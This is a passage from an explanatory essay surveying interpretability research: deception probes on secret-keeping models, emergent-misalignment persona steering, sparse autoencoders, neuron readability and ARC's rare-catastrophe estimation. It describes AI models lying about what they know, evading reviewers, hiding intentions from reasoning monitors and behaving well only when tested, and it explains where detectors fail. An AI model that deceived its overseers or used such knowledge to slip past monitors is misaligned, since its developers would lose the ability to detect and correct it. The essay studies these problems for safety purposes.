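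Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to get better examples in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to each have a secret, checked that each model's written reasoning mentioned it, and asked the model about it. They trained one model to believe that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

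The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to keep a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

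Across 31 models instructed to lie, detection improved as the models became more capable. But two of the three detectors did little better than chance on the trained models. They also did badly when Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender secret as an instruction, so the kind of lie explains part of their failure. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that the training itself made the lies harder for it to detect.

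Another AI that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to choose the examples. They also found that an earlier study had set its probe's threshold incorrectly. The probe had appeared to catch at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, but the corrected figure for lies caught was 73.2%.

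Some probe failures come from narrow training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes failed when the style of the text changed, but that training them on varied styles nearly fixed this. On new styles, the retrained probes ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about 98% of the time. Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that choosing the best general-purpose probe raised this ranking score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. This is evidence against a single deception signal shared by all lies.

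*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. One standard probe scored the lie higher than an honest answer only 12% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Other detectors seemed to do well, but nearly all the lies were denials, so checking only whether an answer denied knowledge ranked 92% of pairs correctly.

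Al Zami and colleagues then compared only cases where the model gave the identical answer, "I do not know the answer," sometimes as a lie and sometimes truthfully. On two of four models, their main directions for deceptive characters did no better than random directions might have. They built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. This knowledge direction separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

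The result gives modest support to Christiano's approach, since it was somewhat easier to find what the model knew than to find its deception, but neither can be done reliably yet. Six detectors were tested with false alarms limited to 1% of honest answers, and none caught even half the lies on any model.

### Directions that change behaviour

A probe can detect something that merely correlates with lying, such as a style of writing. Steering is a stronger test, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it writes and see whether its behaviour changes.

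The clearest results concern models that misbehave in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples, like the insecure code in the previous section. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that a "toxic persona" feature most strongly steers a model towards such behaviour. The training documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four open models, which made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

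In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components involved. They trained three copies of a small model on different kinds of harmful advice, then ranked each copy's attention heads by how far each head moved the model in its misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model.

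| Harmful training | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the differences are large. Steering along the direction instead raised misaligned answers in the sports model from 30 to 48 out of 80.

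Steering tests can mislead, though. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that moderate steering caused the most misbehaviour in one model, while stronger steering made the text incoherent, which could be mistaken for a return to safety. Steering two of the same model's later layers caused almost no misalignment, so someone who tested only those layers could wrongly conclude that the direction had no effect.

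These experiments show that some kinds of bad character have something close to a simple correspondence, at least in the models tested. This counts against the view that a property as broad as misbehaviour must be spread over a whole network. But the AI in Soares's story uses ordinary problem-solving to get past its reviewers because it is trying to finish its work, not because it has a bad character. A developer could remove the toxic persona completely without affecting this behaviour. Even for bad character, the chosen heads were not the whole cause, since 11–23% of answers remained misaligned.

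Soares also expected that it might be easy to make early AI systems seem non-deceptive, so a detector that works today is weak evidence against his argument. The detectors' failures don't confirm his argument either, because most of these failures have more ordinary explanations, such as a probe that learned to recognize the wording of a denial.

Current models also differ from the AI in his story because, as Smith and colleagues note, they still struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down their intentions. For now, people can read a model's plan to avoid review even if the plan has no location in the network. This may change, because models that are penalized for what they write in their reasoning may learn to hide their intentions.

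Researchers could test Soares's argument directly by giving a capable agent something to gain from deceiving people, training it against every signal that detectors can pick up, and checking whether the deception came back through some other mechanism. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, but they consider doing so an important next step.

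## How far trained networks can be taken apart

A probe can only find properties that researchers have thought to look for. To find dangers nobody has thought of, researchers would need to divide a whole network into parts and work out what each part does.

In 2021, Filan and colleagues looked for such parts in the connections between neurons. They found that trained networks usually divide into groups of neurons more cleanly than untrained ones do, and often more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights. They could also train networks to divide more cleanly with little loss of accuracy. But their measure does not show what a group does, and Béna and Goodman found in toy networks that a group need not have a function of its own.

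Most later work looks for parts in a network's activity instead. Anthropic (2023) stated the standard view of the time, that the neuron is a network's most obvious unit but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, a second and wider network may be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train for this purpose:

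1. They run the model they want to understand on a lot of text and record its activations at one place, as a list of numbers x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for each possible feature, and replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each feature's number by a direction for that feature and adds up the results. This gives x̂, a reconstruction of x.
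4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss.
5. People or other language models look at the texts that activate each feature most and write a description of it.

In its original form, the loss is:

loss = Σ(x − x̂)² + λ × Σ|f|

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and none would need to mean anything.

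The earlier example of three colours stored in two neurons shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Pure red gives the activations (1, 0), which an autoencoder can reconstruct exactly by setting its red feature to 1. But with λ at 0.1, it gets a slightly lower loss by understating red:

red at 1: 0² + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

red at 0.95: 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0975

Later designs largely fix this, for example by limiting how many features can be active instead of penalising their size. It is harder to stop the autoencoder from merging features that the network uses separately. Red and green together give (0.5, 0.87). The red and green features can reconstruct this exactly for a penalty of 0.2, but a single "yellow" feature pointing in that direction would do it for 0.1. If yellow is common and the autoencoder has room for another feature, it will tend to learn yellow, even if the network always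 reads red and green separately. Shorter descriptions of the activations get a lower loss, but they may not match the units that the network computes with.

Anthropic first used the method on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and in 2024 extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. OpenAI extracted 16 million from GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from these features, the model did only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore left out much of what made GPT-4 capable, and nobody could check whether the missing part was harmless.

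The practical results were disappointing too. In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported trying to use autoencoder features to detect harmful requests. An ordinary probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not been trained on. A probe that could use only about 20 features did well on the kinds it had been trained on but clearly worse on others. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority. The test was useful but narrow, because a probe needs labelled examples, and features would be most valuable for finding things that nobody has examples of.

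According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same AI got different features. Some features that had looked precise turned out to be vague, such as one for "God" that might respond to any awe-inspiring text. Common interpretability scores often fail to distinguish features that a network has learned from patterns that an autoencoder finds in a network with random weights. Researchers at Anthropic say that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

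### Following a computation through the network

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a way to trace how a network gets from one feature to the next, which a list of active features does not show. Researchers train a "transcoder", which resembles an autoencoder but learns to predict the neurons' output from their input. They substitute its features for the neurons, run this replacement model on a single prompt, and draw a graph of how much each feature influenced the others. They then change some of the features in the original model to see if its answer changes as they would expect from the graph.

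In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. In another, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, so the graph provided information that the model's explanation did not.

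Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, far larger than the toy networks of earlier work, but the researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so even a perfect graph would not decompose the whole model.

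Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. The earlier network with two rotated channels shows why this might work. Although each hidden unit mixes both inputs, its incoming weights are the sum of two parts:

| Hidden unit | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) | (0, −0.71) |
| h₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0) | (0, 0.71) |

Part 1 handles the first channel and part 2 handles the second. If x₂ is zero, deleting part 2 does not change the output. Parameter decomposition uses gradient descent to search for parts like these. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the network must give nearly the same output on each input when it uses only the few parts that matter for that input.

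This method is less advanced than circuit tracing. The versions published in 2025 worked on small artificial networks. Bushnaq and colleagues extended it to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026. Two months later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) said that the field had yet to identify an understandable way to divide up an ordinary model's weights.

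### Reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the standard view of neurons as arbitrary mixtures, which he helped to establish, is mostly wrong. He claims that neurons usually group related things together, and that poor network designs and weak tools made them look arbitrary.

The most famous neuron with mixed meanings was in InceptionV1, an early image model, and responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Other neurons start with one meaning and add related ones during training. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those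 letters.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original model to mix unrelated things in the same neurons, these changes should not have helped so much. It is less clear how far this result applies to language models, which have to represent many more kinds of things.

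In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on what auditors count as one job and how many weak activations they include. The 90% is a share of poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

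Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave more detailed evidence from another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They ran three kinds of test:

- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the experts' neurons. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.
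- They traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.
- AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which another model used to predict their behaviour. It could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When it simulated a neuron's strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

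Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with any particular neuron. The simulation is a harder test because a description has to be fairly exact for the model to run on it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some individual neurons perform unrelated functions.

Two other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons alone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it.

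Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the name "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper), so it is not the mixture of concepts that its inputs suggest. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure covers only concepts contributed at the same moment, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

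### How much the neuron results change

Cammarata's essay compares the 90% with a 2023 project he had started at OpenAI, which could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* calls the work solid and meaningful but says the comparison is not like-for-like. The 1.7% was for an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer figure for comparison, reporting that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons now seem to have one main meaning. Since the 1.7% and 70% are for the same model, the change must come from better tools or looser standards.

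Nanda thinks the standards are too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures to him, and he does not think the work significantly changes the big picture of interpretability. With enough ingenuity, someone can find a phrase that covers almost any set of examples. A description is more convincing if it predicts new examples, as "V shape" does for flames. The prediction tests by Tigges and colleagues are therefore better evidence than any count of clean neurons.

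Those tests also depend on which texts researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is sensible, because an explanation that works only on ordinary text would be least reliable in the unusual situations that matter most for safety.

Another critic, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test of switching off weak activations in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which do not divide their neurons into experts, larger models needed more neurons per token, but these made up a smaller share of their total.

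| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has an expert that is always on, which they had left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that their rule keeps rose from about 8% to about 18%. These results are consistent with the claim that single neurons are readable, but they mean that explaining one token in a larger model takes more neurons.

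### Why readable neurons are not enough

In Simon's account, whether people can study parts separately depends on how strongly the parts interact, not on how easy each one is to describe. Every gate in a computer chip has a simple job, such as giving a 1 when both inputs are 1, but someone who knows what every gate does may still not know whether the chip is running a game or stealing passwords.

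Nanda has made the same point about neurons. As the Hindustan Times reports, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately silly, but there are a great many combinations to rule out. With 286,000 neurons in use on one token:

possible pairs = 286,000 × 285,999 / 2 ≈ 41 billion

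Most of these pairs will not matter, and some important combinations will involve far more than two neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Whether the same is true of a plan or a goal is a separate question that matters much more for alignment.

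The neurons Cammarata describes therefore help mainly with the problem of features sharing neurons, which is only one reason a system may be hard to decompose. They do not show that the connections between neurons are weak or that deception is located in a particular part of the network. They also do not address MIRI's main concern, which is about reasoning that nobody designed.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because every neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He thinks they may find it easier to understand the whole network than to extract one vague concept such as deception, which probably has a finer structure that nobody has seen yet. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

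Some evidence suggests that neurons are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained steering methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. Each of these uses needs only some of the neurons, so the results are not evidence that anyone can account for a whole model.

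According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into understandable components. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of misbehaviour in current models. Lindsey presents the change as a response to urgent needs, so it is not evidence that full decomposition is impossible, but it does leave fewer people working on that goal.

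### Whether finding circuits is computationally hard

The number of combinations would matter less if a fast method could pick out the important ones. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this task probably have no method that is fast on every network.

Proofs of this kind turn a problem that is already known to be hard into a question about a network. Suppose a museum wants to station guards at as few junctions as possible so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. This puzzle belongs to the NP-complete family, like the timetabling problems mentioned earlier. It can be turned into a network in three steps:

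1. Make one neuron for each junction, and switch them all on.
2. Make one neuron for each corridor, which is active if the neuron for at least one of its two junctions is active.
3. Make an output that is active only if every corridor neuron is active.

If we switch off as many junction neurons as possible while keeping the output active, the ones left on mark the smallest possible set of guards. A fast method for finding the smallest working circuit in any network would therefore also solve the museum's problem and every other problem in the family. Checking every subset of junctions is impractical, since 100 junctions have about 10³⁰ subsets.

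For the museum, a quick method can find a set of guards at most twice as large as necessary. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many circuit problems have no quick approximate method like this. Many also stay hard when some property of the network, such as its depth, is small. The researchers also found easier tasks, such as finding a working circuit with at least one part whose removal would break it.

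All such results rest on unproved assumptions, and one of the best known in this field, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. This was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The table shows how this affects claims about circuits.

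| Claim about finding circuits | Assumption it needs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No method is fast on every network | P ≠ NP | Open |
| No method is fast even when a chosen property, such as depth, is small | FPT ≠ W[1], a similar conjecture about problems with one small quantity | Open, but with less support |
| Every method takes exponential time | The Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |

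The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the conjecture in the second row, so refuting the hypothesis removed one reason to believe the conjecture but did not disprove it. The main results of Adolfi and colleagues are of the first two kinds, so they still hold if the conjectures are true. Estimates of how long the search must take are less secure. If the time grew as 2 to the power √n instead of 2 to the power n, a problem of size 100 would take about a thousand steps instead of 10³⁰. An algorithm could refute the hypothesis and still be far slower than that in practice.

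The proofs also concern worst-case networks, such as one built to contain the museum puzzle, and gradient descent may rarely produce such networks. People solve large timetabling problems every day even though the general problem is NP-complete. Hardness results are therefore a weak reason to give up on taking apart the networks developers train. They are a bigger problem for anyone who, like Christiano, wants a method guaranteed to work in every case, if that method depends on finding the smallest circuit.

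### Networks trained to come apart

Developers could avoid much of the search by training networks whose circuits are small from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which limits the interactions that make a network hard to divide.

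One task was to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. People can follow the whole circuit for this:

1. Two neurons in an early layer process the opening mark. One detects that there is a quotation mark, and the other whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
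3. The model predicts the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues measured the size of such circuits by removing as much of each model as they could while it still did the task well. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models with a similar training loss. Removing only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the network, severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

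*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* goes further and reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models have meanings that people can describe, far more than in dense models. Most of the other weights in the sparse models are zero and need no explanation. In ordinary dense networks, a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. The tests used small models, including one trained on simple stories, with Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, as a dense comparison.

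The price of this clarity is very high. Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. In terms of alignment overhead:

100 times the computing power = 9,900% extra

1,000 times the computing power = 99,900% extra

Even the lower figure is about ten times the highest overhead Christiano had thought plausible. Filan and colleagues had made networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but this only meant that the neurons fell into groups, which is far less useful than a circuit people can read.

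Sparse models may come to need less computation, since current chips are designed for dense calculations and waste much of their work on zeros. Gao and colleagues also found that the trade-off between ability and clarity improved as sparse models got larger, which is the trend Christiano's goal requires. But they had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading models have many billions of weights. The tasks in these experiments were simple enough for people to write down the right algorithm in advance, and nobody knows whether a sparse model the size of a leading one would still have small circuits for something like long-term planning.

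Gao and colleagues also tried an approach that needs less compute, in which a sparse model helps to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other. The training required the combined system to keep predicting text well when some layers came from one model and some from the other. Developers could then run the dense model as usual, and the only extra work would be training and studying the sparse one. However, the two models might get the same answer in different ways, and this difference may go unnoticed if the bridges work well on ordinary text.

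## Explanations for a computer to use, not for a person to read

The methods in the previous section all aim for explanations that a person can follow. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has dropped this requirement. Its researchers accept that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as unreadable, provided an algorithm can use it to work out how often the network will do something catastrophic.

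### The number the Center wants

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the target as an average:

E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D

- M is the AI model, x is an input such as a user's request, and M(x) is what the model does in response.
- C is a catastrophe detector, which gives 1 if the response is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Developers might build it out of other AI models that investigate each response at length.
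- D is a distribution, a rule for how likely each possible input is.
- E is the expectation, the average over all the inputs that D could produce.

Because C is always 0 or 1, this average is the probability that the model does something catastrophic when it receives an input from D. The Center wants to use this probability in training. One process would look for a distribution that makes it as large as possible, while gradient descent would change the model to make it as small as possible.

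Developers would normally estimate such a number by sampling, which means running the model on many inputs and counting the catastrophes. This works badly for rare events. If one input in a million leads to a catastrophe, then:

chance that a million samples contain no catastrophe = (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe to within about 10%, developers need to see about 100 catastrophes, because the random error in a count of 100 is about 10. If about one sample in a million is a catastrophe, that takes 100 million samples.

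Someone who can see why a catastrophe happens may not need any samples to estimate its probability. Suppose a model has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and it does something catastrophic whenever 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is greater than 4.75. This sum also follows a Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. From a standard table, the chance that it exceeds 4.75 is about one in a million.

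The reduction in runs can be much larger. In the Center's own example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. But if the conditions were not in fact independent, the estimate could be far too low.

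### The matching sampling principle

The Center believes that every network has an explanation of this kind. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm with a good enough explanation can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation.

The formal version treats the detector as part of the network, so that the output is simply a number to average. It uses θ for the network's weights, π for the explanation, and ε for the tolerance, which sets how accurate the answer must be. The input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For every network design M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, and for every ε above zero:

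1. G takes at most a constant multiple of (time to run the network once) / ε².
2. The average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x M_θ(c, x)]² is at most ε² × the average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)].
3. G is "mechanistic".

E_x and Var_x are the mean and variance over the possible values of x. The time and error limits both come from sampling, because running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes about that much time and gives about that much squared error. If ε is 0.01, the estimator has enough time to run the network 10,000 times. For an output that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the estimator's typical error can be at most 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

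Without the random context c, the explanation π could simply contain the answer, and the principle would be trivially true of every network. Because π is fixed before c is chosen, the same explanation has to help with many different questions about the network.

Suppose a circuit calculates "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", where the three inputs are independent and each is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the brackets as independent gets 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs true exactly when all three inputs are true. With an explanation that included the fact that x₂ appears in both brackets, the estimator could correct its mistake.

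The Center has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must work from the network's structure and never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but running the network on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. With 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero when n is large, until an explanation shows why the other outputs should also be 1.

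Treating evidence this way is sensible when a model may be deceptive, because a model that behaves well whenever somebody tests it will mislead anyone who relies on samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim as breaking a network into pieces that cannot conspire. Studying one neuron at a time would fail, because deception would come from how the neurons work together. The Center's algorithms instead try to write the estimate as a sum of simple terms whose errors have no reason to be correlated. This is still a decomposition, but of the probability calculation rather than the network.

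The principle guarantees only that an estimator can match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may have no structure. If an output depends on ten input bits in a completely random way, there are 1,024 cases and no shortcut. An estimator with time to check 512 of them will do only slightly better than sampling. The Center expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which is a reasonable hope because they have a great deal of structure.

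An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so the Center has a second version, called "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm tracks the training and builds up π in about the time that training takes. This would add an overhead of roughly 100% to training, which is within the range Christiano had thought plausible, though the percentage would not shrink as models grew. Winer expects developers to use the explanation to align an ordinary network and then deploy that network, so running the finished model need not take more compute.

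### Passing an estimate through a layer

A mechanistic estimator can send a summary of all the inputs through a network at once, whereas sampling sends one input at a time. In cumulant propagation, the Center's main method, the summary is made of cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first- and second-order cumulants are the mean and variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. Third-order and higher cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero.

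A network small enough to work through by hand has two independent Gaussian inputs, again with mean 0 and variance 1, and two hidden units:

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂

Replacing negative values of z₁ and z₂ with zero gives h₁ and h₂. The output is h₁ − h₂, again with zero in place of any negative value. The estimator finds the average output like this:

1. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are independent.
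2. When zero replaces the negative half of such a Gaussian, the mean becomes 0.40 and the variance 0.34. These are the values for h₁ and h₂.
3. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68, so its standard deviation is 0.83.
4. If this difference were Gaussian, replacing its negative values with zero would give a mean of 0.83 × 0.40 = 0.33.

The exact answer is 0.28. The estimate is too high because the difference is not Gaussian. Both hidden units are zero a quarter of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.31.

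Wide networks are easier in this respect. When a neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related units, the total is nearly Gaussian, so the corrections are small. But each extra layer adds its own errors to those from earlier layers.

### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a simple network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. When the method tracked cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in a layer.

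They proved that their best method beats sampling by a factor of n:

time for sampling to reach a squared error of ε²: proportional to n² / ε²

time for the mechanistic method: proportional to n / ε²

The proof covers networks of a fixed depth as they get very wide, when ε is small enough. It also assumes that the rule applied at each unit is a polynomial. The experiments used a rule that is not a polynomial, replacing negative numbers with zero, and still found the expected improvement. The table gives results for layers of 256 units.

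| Hidden layers | Best mechanistic methods compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10–100 times better |
| 8 | Start to do worse when they track fourth-order cumulants |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the Center's programs are often slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them. Their weakness on deeper networks may be harder to fix, and leading language models have far more than eight layers.

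The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues made the last step of a network output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once an event is rarer than 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000), and it outperformed every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

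The Alignment Research Center has also matched sampling on other random problems, including estimating how many settings satisfy a random logic puzzle. It has since developed more general methods for averages of random products. In 2026 it started a contest to let outsiders work on the problem of random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes for algorithms that estimate a random network's average output from its weights.

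### Networks that have learned something

A random network does nothing useful or dangerous, but every network starts out random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the "base case" of a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a claim for the first number and then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The equivalent of the second part, still to be found, is a way to keep the estimate accurate after each step of training.

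Trained networks are much harder to analyze than random ones, because training can make particular high-order interactions important, and the method for random networks leaves these out. The Center wants the explanation to list the interactions the estimator should track, with the list updated as the weights change.

Its first serious attempt dealt with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the weights after that layer. By late 2025, its researchers believed they could collect the necessary information during training and store it in the explanation, but they had only partly worked out how to turn this information into an estimate fast enough. Even a full solution would cover a narrow case, since real training changes every layer.

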